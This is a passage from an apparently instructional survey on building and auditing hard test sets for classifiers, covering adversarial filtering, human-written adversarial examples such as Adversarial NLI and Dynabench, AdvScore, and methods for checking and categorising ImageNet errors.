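| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.1 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.4 points |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.5 points |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.0 point |

Larger panels helped, but models still took an extra penalty when the panel included others from their family. On BigCodeBench, when one family supplied four of the eight panel members, other models from that family scored about 0.7 points lower than with a panel that had one member from the family. These results come from programming tasks and exam questions, so the effects may differ in size for image classifiers.

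Testers should therefore leave the filtering models and closely related models out of any ranking, or report them separately. They should also publish the names of the filtering models, the filtering rule and each model's answers, so that others can check for this bias. A varied panel of filtering models won't fix labelling errors, though, and Phang and colleagues note that it costs more to run.

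Recent test sets differ in how many models they use to filter examples. *FLEX* (2025), a test of fairness in language models, used only GPT-3.5 and excluded a scenario if the model gave a fair response in at least three of five runs. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance, but the set is still tailored to one model's failures. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used models from five families to filter its questions. To look for bias, it compared 15 models from those families with three general-purpose models from other families. This check is useful, but three models are too few to show how models from other families typically perform.

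Filtering directly for a known shortcut may remove it more effectively. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tried this on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models give true answers, in which superficial features could help to tell true answers from false ones. After AFLite had reduced the data to 476 pairs of answers, a check based on six such features still separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.603, where 0.5 is guessing. A filter aimed at those features kept the same number of pairs and lowered the AUC to 0.528.

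Whatever the filter, the tester should also set aside an unfiltered random sample of the candidate pool before filtering begins. This sample gives the error rate that the filtered set can't, and it shows whether a difference between two classifiers holds across the whole pool. If the filter removes a share W of the examples, then

lead in the whole pool = (1 − W) × lead on kept examples + W × lead on removed examples

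Suppose a filter removes 89% of the pool, as the ResNet-50 filter did with the dragonflies, and classifier A leads classifier B by 6 points on the examples that remain. If B leads by 1 point on the removed examples, B is more accurate on the whole pool.

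## Asking people to fool the model

Filtering can only keep examples already in the candidate pool. Adversarial collection means asking people to write or find new examples that a model misclassifies. It suits text because a person can write a sentence, see the model's prediction and try again within a minute or two.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) set out a procedure that many later projects copied. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task in two of the datasets that Phang and colleagues filtered. The classifier decides whether a passage entails a short statement (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). The adversary model in the first round was BERT-Large, trained on two existing NLI collections.

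1. A writer, recruited on Mechanical Turk, receives a short Wikipedia passage and a target label, such as "contradiction".
2. The writer composes a hypothesis that fits the target label but that the model might get wrong.
3. The model answers at once, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
4. If the model's answer matches the target, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
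5. When the model gets one wrong, the writer explains why they think it did.
6. Two other people, the verifiers, check the label. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie. The researchers discard the example if the writer and the verifiers still differ.
7. The writer earns a bonus if the model was wrong and the verifiers confirmed the label.

Setting the target label in advance stops a writer from submitting any odd sentence and choosing whichever label makes the model look wrong.

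One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer, whose target label was "contradiction", wrote the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat. The model predicted "entailment". One verifier chose "contradiction" and another chose "neutral", perhaps because a weapon made for close combat might still be useful at a distance. A third verifier chose "contradiction", so the example stayed.

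The test set contains only verified errors, while the training set also includes examples that the model got right. Some writers' examples went only into the test set, so a model could not score well just by learning the habits of the writers in the training set.

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. For the second and third, they trained several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, partly on the examples from earlier rounds. A randomly chosen copy answered each hypothesis a writer submitted, which made it harder to exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third round added news, fiction, speech and how-to articles.

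### Many apparent errors fail verification

| Round | Apparent error rate | Verified error rate | Apparent errors that failed verification | Average tries | Average time per verified example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3, all sources | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 53% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

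The apparent error rate counts every example where the model disagreed with the writer, while the verified error rate counts only those whose labels other people confirmed. In the second round, about half of the apparent errors were not confirmed, so a tester who skipped this check would have reported about twice as many errors.

Between the first two rounds, verified errors fell from 18 to 8 per 100 examples, but apparent errors that failed verification fell only from 11 to 9. So, as with filtering, doubtful labels made up a larger share of the apparent errors when the model was better.

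Verification doesn't remove every doubtful label. When an expert linguist reviewed 500 verified examples from each round, 3% to 4% were still ambiguous or had a debatable label.

At the first round's average speed, collecting 1,000 verified examples takes about 55 hours. At the second round's speed, it takes about 99 hours. It also requires about 2,060 apparent errors, and therefore more than 4,100 judgements from verifiers.

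The falling error rate suggests that the models improved, but the researchers also changed the procedure between rounds. Allowing ten tries instead of five lowers the rate by itself, because writers can add more failed attempts on difficult passages. Pay also rose, and the passages were new. A tester who wants to compare two classifiers by their verified error rates should assign writers to them at random and keep the passages, pay and number of tries the same.

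### Dynabench and starting from a real sentence

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into an open-source website. Its first four tasks were NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. Writers could see the model's probabilities and which words had most influenced its answer.

In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether writers are better at fooling a sentiment classifier when they have a starting point. They asked some workers to write sentences from scratch that the classifier would wrongly label as positive, negative or neutral. Other workers received a real sentence from a Yelp review as a prompt, which they could edit.

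Many people writing from scratch found they could fool the model by reporting someone else's opinion and rejecting it, and dozens of examples did this. A sentence might say that others had promised something great, then add that they were mistaken. The prompted sentences were longer, had a more varied vocabulary and looked more like ordinary review sentences. The comparison came from small pilot rounds, but the difference was clear enough that Potts and colleagues used only prompts from then on.

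Workers fooled the model about 19% of the time. Many wrote sentences with mixed feelings, which is one reason the rate wasn't higher. Verifiers could label these sentences "mixed", but the classifier had no such label, so the researchers left them out of the test set. Instructions for writers should therefore list which inputs are out of scope.

Dynabench also supported later research, including a 20-round experiment, described below, that used its software. But *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) found that most Dynabench tasks still reported no human score. Without a human score, a low model score could mean either that the model is weak or that the examples are unreasonable.

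### Beat the AI and stronger adversaries

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied how the choice of model to fool affects the questions people write in *Beat the AI*. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. If the model's answer overlapped enough with theirs (an F1 above 40%), the question had failed to fool the model and they had to try again. The researchers collected 12,000 questions with each of three models, each better than the last on SQuAD.

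| Adversary | F1 on SQuAD | Writers' success rate | Questions that other people could answer | Human F1 on the test set | Retrained copy's exact-match score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59% | 88% | 78.5 | 12% |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47% | 85% | 76.9 | 19% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44% | 83% | 73.7 | 16% |

Stronger adversaries were harder to fool, and the questions that fooled them were harder for people too. A question counted as answerable if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer, and the researchers removed the rest from the test sets. This rule is lenient towards ambiguous questions, but it can discard valid questions that are difficult.

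The last column shows how much the results depend on a single training run. Each adversary scored zero on its own test set by design. When the researchers retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, the new copies matched the expected answer exactly on 12% to 19% of the questions. This dependence doesn't matter to a tester looking for faults in one particular classifier, but someone making a claim about a type of model should use several copies, as Nie and colleagues did.

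Sets built with a weak adversary can also quickly become easy. A RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and all three new collections later reached an F1 of 74 on the BiDAF set, close to the human score.

### CATS4ML, a search through existing images

Most people can write a sentence faster than they can produce a new photograph, so organisers can ask them to search for existing images instead. In the CATS4ML challenge, which ran for four months in 2021, participants searched Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million images. Software had assigned most of the collection's labels. Participants chose from 23 labels, including "bird", "muffin" and "nurse", and submitted images where they thought the software was wrong about the chosen label.

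*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes submissions from only ten people. Eight came from academia and two from industry, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023). The ten submitted more than 14,000 image-label pairs.

| Stage | Pairs | Share of unique pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid submissions | 13,683 | |
| Unique pairs | 10,668 | 100% |
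| Clear to people | 6,564 | 62% |
| Clear to people, and at least one of six models wrong | 4,780 | 45% |
| Clear to people, and all six models wrong | 710 | 7% |

A pair counted as clear if at least 66% of annotators agreed on whether the label applied. The other 38% of pairs were ambiguous, despite up to 33 judgements on each. "Coach" was ambiguous in 187 of 215 cases, because a photograph seldom shows whether a person coaches a team. Even "bird" was ambiguous in about half of its 2,781 cases, which included paintings, team mascots and roast chickens.

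The organisers could have avoided some of this ambiguity by deciding beforehand whether a painted bird counts. ImageNetV2's instructions, for example, excluded drawings and paintings. Other questions, such as whether a person in a white coat is a physician, can't be answered from the picture alone.

The wording of the verification question also mattered. Parrish and colleagues first asked annotators whether the label applied to the image, then asked new annotators whether a machine's answer was correct for 8,326 of the same image-label pairs. The result changed for 36% of these pairs, usually between a clear answer and an ambiguous one. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. Some of the change may come from using different annotators, but asking verifiers for the label without showing them the model's answer is still safer.

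The six models were all variants of one image classifier, developed between 2015 and 2022, so classifiers with other designs may not make the 710 errors they shared. But the search method works with a new classifier. For a wildlife classifier, naturalists could look through their own photographs for ones it gets wrong, while biologists who haven't seen the classifier's answers confirm the species.

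### Choosing and paying participants

Ordinary online workers can find many errors in everyday language, but they need screening and training. Bartolo and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Each worker practised writing and answering questions, and a researcher reviewed the results before admitting the worker. Also requiring Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification didn't substantially change quality, and it slowed collection by nearly 90%.

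The researchers also kept checking workers after admitting them. For a worker who had completed n tasks, they reviewed 5 × log₁₀(n) + 1 tasks, rounded down, which is 11 out of 100 or 16 out of 1,000. If fewer than 80% of those were acceptable, they discarded everything that worker had written.

Some subjects may need expert writers. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) found in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* that online workers often wrote ambiguous trivia questions, such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?", so they recruited experienced trivia writers instead. These writers produced 399 questions, but only 182 remained after an editor and teams of expert players removed the poor ones. For hate speech, the Dynabench team hired and trained analysts. Kiela and colleagues predicted that linguists would become essential as models became harder to fool.

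A fixed payment per task becomes less fair as the model improves, because each task takes longer. Bartolo and colleagues paid $2 for a task of up to five successful questions, whichever model the worker faced. The average task took 9.2 minutes against BiDAF and 12 minutes against BERT, so the hourly rate fell from about $13 to $10. They spent about $27,000 in total, including training and verification, for 36,000 questions, or 75 cents each.

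It is better to pay writers for their time and add a bonus for each verified error. If the bonus depends only on the model's answer, writers can earn it by mislabeling an easy example. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) paid bonuses only after verification and barred people from working as both writers and verifiers.

### Repeated tricks and small variations

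Writers who find a trick that works have a reason to repeat it, especially if they can earn a bonus, so the test set may contain hundreds of examples but only a few distinct failures. Tedeschi and colleagues warn that collecting data this way can exaggerate rare events and concentrate on a few properties of one model.

Prompts help because they make writers start from different material. Potts and colleagues used a different prompt for every test example. A tester can also limit the number of examples from each writer, pay only once for each trick, and remove near-copies before verification. In CATS4ML, 22% of the valid submissions were duplicates.

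The number of writers also affects precision. Suppose 30 people each write 40 examples, and results within one person's work have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for grouped examples given earlier, the 1,200 examples carry about as much information as 245 independent ones. With 120 people writing ten each, the figure rises to about 630.

Having some writers contribute only to the test set helps to show whether a retrained model has learned the other writers' habits. Before any training on adversarial examples, RoBERTa scored 31.1% on the whole Adversarial NLI test set and 31.4% on the test-only writers' examples. After training on all three rounds, it scored 53.7% on the whole set and 49.7% on those writers' examples. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but BERT and XLNet also scored 3 to 5 points lower on the test-only writers' examples after the same training. This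 suggests the models had learned some of the other writers' habits.

Another check is to hide part of the input. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses without the passages. It scored 46% on the second round's test set and 43% on the third's, where guessing gives 33%, so some of the labels must have been predictable from the wording. For example, people may use "not" more often when writing a contradiction. The model that was given the passages too did only 2 to 3 points better, so these sets were also very hard for it.

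### AdvScore, a measure of fair difficulty

A good adversarial example is hard for models but reasonable for people. Sung and colleagues designed AdvScore to measure this. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's skill and each question's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers include people and models.

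The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. An ambiguous question such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi, has a γ near zero, because skill hardly affects whether someone gives the expected answer.

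AdvScore combines three quantities for each question:

- **Margin, μ.** The chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above average within each group.
- **Disagreement, δ.** How much the chance of a correct answer varies among the most skilled people, measured as the average distance from their mean.
- **Discriminability, κ.** How much the question reveals about skill. For a positive γ, the definition simplifies to 1 − e^(−γ).

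The formula is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

One question asked for the president of the country represented by the second letter of "BRICS". The human response was "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia". The question's margin was 0.19. If its other two values equal the averages for its dataset, δ = 0.08 and κ = 0.93, its score is 0.19 / 1.08 × 1.93 = 0.34. A negative score would mean the question is easier for models than for people.

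The penalty for disagreement is fairly weak. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their average distance from the mean can't exceed 0.5, and δ can lower a score by at most a third. Ambiguous questions score badly mainly because a γ near zero makes the margin small. AdvScore also needs answers from many people, so it is a poor substitute for verifying each label.

Sung and colleagues compared their own trivia set, AdvQA, with three older adversarial sets. They recalculated the scores as new models appeared between 2020 and 2024.

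| Set | Content | Margin in 2024 | AdvScore in 2024 | Change over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvQA | Trivia | 0.17 | 0.31 | Smallest decline |
| TrickMe | Trivia | 0.09 | 0.13 | Sharp decline from 2020, but still positive |
| FM2 | Claims to check | −0.05 | −0.07 | Negative since 2022 |
| Bamboogle | Two-step general knowledge | −0.12 | −0.21 | Negative since 2022 |

By 2024, two of the older sets had become easier for models than for people. AdvQA's lead is harder to interpret because the people answering differed between sets. Online workers answered Bamboogle, and the recorded response to a question about the director of the highest-grossing film was "No idea". AdvQA's participants also included eight teams of trivia experts, whose skill would raise the margin. Its question writers were also competing for prizes based on AdvScore.

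For *AUDITA*, Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026) collected trivia questions about audio clips. Nobody wrote the questions against a live model, but they were still much harder for models than for people. Quiz enthusiasts averaged 32% when they had to supply the answer themselves, while 18 models averaged less than 9%.

The gap probably overstates the weakness of the best current systems. Sixteen of the models were fairly small open ones, and the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the latest. On four-option multiple-choice versions, the models averaged 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some may have failed to return a valid choice, which is a different fault from misunderstanding the audio.

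### Repeating the rounds

Developers can respond to ageing test sets by collecting errors, retraining the model on them and asking people to fool the new version. Wallace and colleagues tested what happens after many rounds. They used a simpler version of NLI, in which a hypothesis either follows from the passage or doesn't, and collected examples in three ways:

- writers saw no model
- writers tried to fool a model that stayed the same
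- writers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Each group wrote 550 hypotheses a round for 20 rounds, all about the same ten paragraphs. The researchers then trained a model on each group's verified examples and tested it on about 1,000 new examples that experts had written without a model.

In the first four rounds, the examples written without a model were the most useful for training, but by the end, those written against the changing model were best. The model trained on them reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The examples written against the changing model were also longer and more varied, but each cost about twice as much.

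The experiment assumes that intensive work on ten paragraphs resembles much longer work on many paragraphs. The evidence for that is limited, because the three final models performed about equally well on NLI examples from other sources. The experiment also measures how useful the examples are for training rather than for testing. But writers fooled the unchanging model at a roughly constant rate over the 20 rounds, so a tester shouldn't expect one set of a few hundred errors to reveal all of a classifier's faults.

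*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes repeated rounds mathematically. In each round, developers train a new classifier on an equal mix of the original data and the errors from every earlier round. Each classifier misclassifies at most a fraction ε of its mix, and the final prediction is a majority vote of all the classifiers. The theory assumes that a perfect classifier exists, and that annotators find all of a classifier's errors in their true proportions and label them correctly.

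Three rounds help if the original data match the population. The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of the population. Its errors make up half of the second classifier's mix, so the second can be wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of those errors. Both are therefore wrong together on at most 2ε² of the population. Similar reasoning for the third round shows that at least two of the three are wrong on at most 11ε² of the population. With ε = 1%, the vote's error is at most 0.11%.

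Further rounds may not help, because each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of the mix. By the tenth retraining, each set is one eleventh of the mix, so a classifier with 1% error overall could be wrong on 11% of any one set. It can therefore get examples wrong that earlier classifiers had learned to get right. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the vote's error stays at or above ε²/8, however many rounds there are.

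That limit is tiny for an accurate classifier, about one error in 80,000 when ε = 1%. The simulations are a more practical reason for concern. Shirali and colleagues ran the process on CIFAR-10 and an NLI collection, with a computer instead of people finding the errors. They used only examples that a reference classifier had labelled correctly, so zero error was possible, but the error levelled off above zero.

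Wrong labels make the problem worse. If part of the population has random labels, no classifier can learn to predict them, so classifiers keep making errors on those examples. When their share of the population is larger than ε, these examples eventually make up a substantial part of the collected data. They accumulate as they do with filtering, and this can continue from round to round.

A tester who only wants to find the faults of one finished classifier doesn't need to retrain it. The tester can just run a second round with new writers and new source material, and see whether they find the same kinds of error. If the developer retrains the classifier on the results, those examples can no longer serve as a fresh test, and the next round needs new ones.

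## Sorting the model's errors and confirming a pattern

When a classifier's answer on a fresh test set disagrees with the label, either one may be wrong, so the tester has to check the apparent errors before grouping them by likely cause. The tester then has to test any suspected cause on new examples, because a pattern found in the errors may be a coincidence.

### Checking whether the errors are real

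Wrong labels are common among the errors that many classifiers share, as they are in filtered sets. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear result in the ReImageNet relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, and 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object.

*When does dough become a bagel?* describes a thorough review of one classifier's errors. ViT-3B, among the best image classifiers of 2022, made 676 apparent errors on about 20,000 ImageNet images, even though the labels already allowed for several objects per image. Five of the researchers formed a panel:

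1. They started with the 221 answers that no earlier model had given. Each panellist saw the image, the classifier's answer and confidence, the accepted labels and any labels that earlier reviewers had rejected. They could also browse other images of the class to see what it covered.
2. Each panellist judged whether the answer was correct, unclear or wrong, and whether the original label was wrong.
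3. The panel discussed every image without a unanimous verdict, then took a majority vote. A tie counted as unclear.
4. They went through all the remaining errors again, overturned some more, and gave each of the rest a category and a severity.

The discussions changed some outcomes because one person often noticed evidence that the others had missed. To decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up what taxis look like there. The car was a taxi, as the classifier had predicted.

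In total, 298 of the 676 apparent errors (44%) were correct or unclear answers, or had a faulty original label. The panel then reviewed another strong classifier, Greedy Soups, and found that 92 of its 198 new answers also fell into one of these groups. A new classifier's errors therefore need their own review, even on a test set that people have already corrected.

As with first-pass labels, it is safer if reviewers don't know which answer came from the classifier. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, annotators saw the candidate labels in random order, with the sources hidden.

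### Categories and severity

The panel sorted ViT-3B's 378 remaining errors into four categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confusion with a similar class | 64% | A wall clock called a sundial |
| Object with no ImageNet class, given a similar one | 14% | A chinchilla called a hamster |
| Spurious correlation | 14% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no such computer |
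| Unusual example of its class | 8% | A stove called a hamper |

An error counted as major if a person who understood the classes would find it obviously wrong, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing two similar dog breeds counted as minor. About 40% of the errors were major.

A developer can use an error's category, such as a spurious correlation, to choose what to test next, and its severity to decide what to fix first. The right severity scale depends on how the classifier is used. To a biologist counting a rare fox, confusing it with a common fox could matter more than calling a rock a bear.

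The researchers also made a small test set, ImageNet-M. They ran three more strong classifiers on the 155 images where ViT-3B had made a major error, and kept the 68 on which at least three of the four classifiers made one. ViT-3B scores zero on this set because every image came from its own major errors. The best classifier not used in the selection got 42 right. With so few images, that score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but a developer can look at every failure.

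Sorting doesn't always reveal a pattern. The panel also counted how often ViT-3B confused each pair of classes, and most pairs came up only once or twice. The two most common came up five times each, so adding training data for a few classes would have fixed few of the errors.

### Auditing only the errors inflates accuracy

Suppose a classifier agrees with the labels on 800 of 1,000 items. Reviewers check the other 200 and find that the classifier was right on 90 of them. Accuracy seems to rise from 80% to 89%.

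That calculation assumes all 800 unchecked answers are right, but the classifier may have given the same wrong answer as the label on some of them. Suppose the reviewers also check a random 200 of the 800 and find ten such cases. That is 5%, or about 40 of the 800, so the corrected accuracy is (800 − 40 + 90) / 1,000 = 85%. This estimate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points because the reviewers checked only a sample of the 800.

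The bias can be much larger on a test set with many wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a CLIP model got wrong however the researchers cropped them. Guo rescored the best of 103 classifiers on the half of the collection that came from ImageNet. Its accuracy rose by 8.0 points when the correct classes were accepted alongside the old labels, but by only 1.0 point when the only accepted classes were those that annotators had found in the image. The classifier gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes.

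*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* relabelled all 50,000 validation images, whether or not any classifier had got them wrong. On the images that show at least one ImageNet class, the new labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%, probably because it had learned some of the original labels' mistakes and so lost about as many correct answers as it gained.

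Medical researchers call this problem discrepant analysis. When a new test disagrees with an older one, the laboratory runs a third test on those samples only. According to *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, this usually makes the new test look better than it is. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the same problem.

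Reviewers who are short of time can check a larger share of the errors than of the apparent successes, as long as they sample each group at random and scale the results up to the full group. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predictions of which labels are wrong to choose what experts check next. Its method gives an interval for the corrected score that stays valid no matter when the experts stop, and typically needed substantially fewer checks than competing methods with the same guarantee.

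### Labelling causes with a fixed list

After removing the false errors, the tester can record features that might explain the rest, using a fixed list so that the records are comparable. Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) used 16 factors in *ImageNet-X*, including pose, background, lighting, texture, size and whether something blocks the object. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and ticked every factor that differed. They also described the main difference in their own words, which let the researchers pick one main factor per image and check that the list covered the common answers.

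Annotators ticked "pose" on 39,862 images, about 80% of the total, so unusual poses appear in most of the images a classifier gets right as well as most of those it gets wrong. A tester who looked only at the errors might blame pose. Annotators therefore need to label the correctly classified images in the same way as the errors, preferably without knowing which are which.

A wildlife example with invented numbers shows the difference. The classifier gets 200 of 1,000 night pictures wrong.

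| Feature | Among 200 errors | Among 800 correct answers | Error rate with the feature | Error rate without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal partly hidden | 120 (60%) | 480 (60%) | 20% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 40 (20%) | 40 (5%) | 50% | 17% |

Hidden animals appear in three times as many errors as blur does, but hiding makes no difference to the error rate. Idrissi and colleagues measure this with an error ratio:

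error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / overall error rate

This equals the factor's share of the errors divided by its share of all images. It is 50% / 20% = 2.5 for motion blur and 1 for partly hidden animals.

A vision transformer (a common type of image classifier) with 84% accuracy had about twice its overall error rate for texture, blocked objects and unusual subtypes of a class. Pose was among the factors with the lowest error rates. Some of these estimates are imprecise. Only 80 images had a blocking object as their main factor, so the error rate of about 33% for that group has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

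A high ratio still doesn't prove that the factor causes the errors. Blurred animals, for example, may also be further from the camera. Wrong labels can produce the same pattern. Idrissi and colleagues found that the original ImageNet labels were least accurate on the same factors on which classifiers did poorly.

### Tags for text, and how well annotators agree

The causes of errors are harder to label in text, because a feature can be present without affecting the answer. For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues used six broad types of inference. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, expanded these to 40 tags arranged in levels. "Numerical", for example, includes counting and dates. They gave a tag only if a person would need that kind of reasoning to reach the right label, so a date that didn't affect the label got no tag. Explanations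 of the model's failures from the people who wrote the test examples can suggest tags, but they are guesses.

One linguist tagged 3,200 examples, which took several hundred hours. Another tagged 200 of them as a check. On average, the two agreed on whether a given broad tag applied in 92% of examples, and on whether a given detailed tag applied in 75%.

Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, but chance agreement depends on how common a tag is. If two people each gave a tag to a random 10% of examples, they would agree 82% of the time, mostly on leaving it out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

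kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Many of the detailed tags were rare, so 75% raw agreement may be little or no better than chance for some of them, and conclusions drawn from the broad tags are safer.

The examples also come only from verified errors, which limits what the tags can show. Numerical reasoning appeared in 41% of examples in the first round, 39% in the second and 20% in the third. The third round added new kinds of text, which explains the fall without any improvement in the models. Across all rounds, about 40% of the Wikipedia examples involved numbers, compared with 3.5% of those based on fiction.

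### Automatic sorting

Software can sort errors much faster than a panel. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* applied the panel's categories to 962 classifiers by checking explanations from least to most severe. The software first accepts answers that are correct under overlapping or additional labels. It then checks whether the answer and the label are in the same group of similar classes, using 161 groups that the researchers defined by hand. Next, it checks for objects outside ImageNet's classes, unusual examples and spurious correlations. To find spurious correlations, it looks for pairs of classes that often appear together, such as ski masks and skis. It counts any remaining error as an unexplained failure.

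An error with several possible causes is attributed to the least severe one, so the leftover failures are more likely to be serious. As classifier accuracy increased, the number of these failures fell faster than the total number of errors.

The researchers compared the software with the human panel on ViT-3B's 378 errors. The software left 62 unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73% of the rest, though agreement varied widely between categories.

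| Panel's category | Errors | Software chose the same category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confusion with a similar class | 242 | 192 (79%) |
| Object with no ImageNet class | 54 | 20 (37%) |
| Unusual example | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 (13%) |

The software is therefore useful for setting aside confusions between similar classes but poor at finding spurious correlations. Its results for unusual examples also aren't independent of the panel, which supplied its list of them. But the panel wasn't always right. When the researchers reviewed the 85 errors that the panel and the software had categorized differently, they clearly preferred the panel's choice for only 32.

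### Multimodal models as reviewers

Multimodal models can now do some of this work, but their reliability varies across image sets. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check images for wrong labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models flagged it.

| Images | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels that the models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random ImageNet images | 68% | 47% |
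| ImageNet images that other classifiers got wrong | 86% | 68% |

On ImageNet-A, the two models flagged only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found. A tester should therefore measure the models' accuracy on a sample of the new test set before relying on them.

Models are more useful for suggesting what people should check. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, annotators rechecked nearly 3,000 images where their earlier labels disagreed with ImageNet's. They accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside their own, for only about half of the images, so a person should still make the decision.

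Raters agree moderately on what causes a model's errors. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) studied multimodal models' errors on text shown as images. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and a pair of human experts working together each sorted 50 errors by cause. Kappa between the experts and each model was at least 0.57, and all three gave the same cause in 68% of cases. They tended to disagree on borderline cases, such as errors where a model might have either misunderstood a concept or reasoned badly from it.

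High agreement can also come from how a study assigns causes. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 labelled the causes of errors on questions about images. When two models got the same question wrong, their errors received the same label in up to 71–76% of cases. The models may well have failed for the same reason, but GPT-5 may also have based many labels more on the question than on what each model did. GPT-5 labelled both models' errors, and a separate classifier that saw only the input could narrow the cause to two of 12 labels with 73–78% accuracy.

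### Confirming a suspected failure mode

Suppose the biologist suspects that the wildlife classifier fails on coyotes standing in tall grass. A test on new pictures could work like this:

1. Write a description that other people can apply, such as "grass covers at least a third of the coyote's body".
2. Collect new coyote pictures that fit the description, and a comparison group from the same cameras and hours with little or no grass. Match the distance to the animal as well.
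3. Have people decide which pictures belong in each group without seeing the classifier's answers.
4. Run the classifier and compare the error rates, keeping every picture with a clear label.

If the classifier gets 30% of 200 grass pictures wrong and 15% of 200 others, the difference is 15 points, plus or minus 8. That would confirm that it does worse on coyotes in tall grass, though the grass might not be the cause. Photographing the same spot before and after someone cuts the grass would be a stronger test of whether the grass causes the errors.

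The new difference will often be smaller than the one that prompted the test, because people tend to notice groups that had many errors by chance. If the difference disappears, the tester should report that too.

### AdaVision, a search guided by failures

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that helps people find and refine such descriptions. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion captioned web images. The user marks a few of the classifier's answers as right or wrong and rejects pictures that don't fit. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked pictures, favouring failures. As a pattern emerges, the user can make the description more specific. GPT-3 also generates new descriptions to try.

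Forty people with training in machine learning tested image classifiers, object detectors and captioning systems for 15 to 20 minutes at a time. They found nearly twice as many failures as with a plain text search. One classifier, ViT-H/14, often labeled bananas on kitchen worktops as "microwave" and witches riding brooms as "cauldron".

The searches show only that failures exist, so Gao and colleagues measured how often they occur. They took 30 descriptions covering six classes and labelled 50 new pictures matching each description, leaving out any that users had already seen. For comparison, they did the same with a plain description of each class and with descriptions from Domino, a program that groups a classifier's errors and writes a caption for each group.

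| Description | ViT-H/14 error rate | ResNet-50 error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A photo of" the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two versions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 25.5% and 20.4% |
| AdaVision users | 28.5% | 56.9% |

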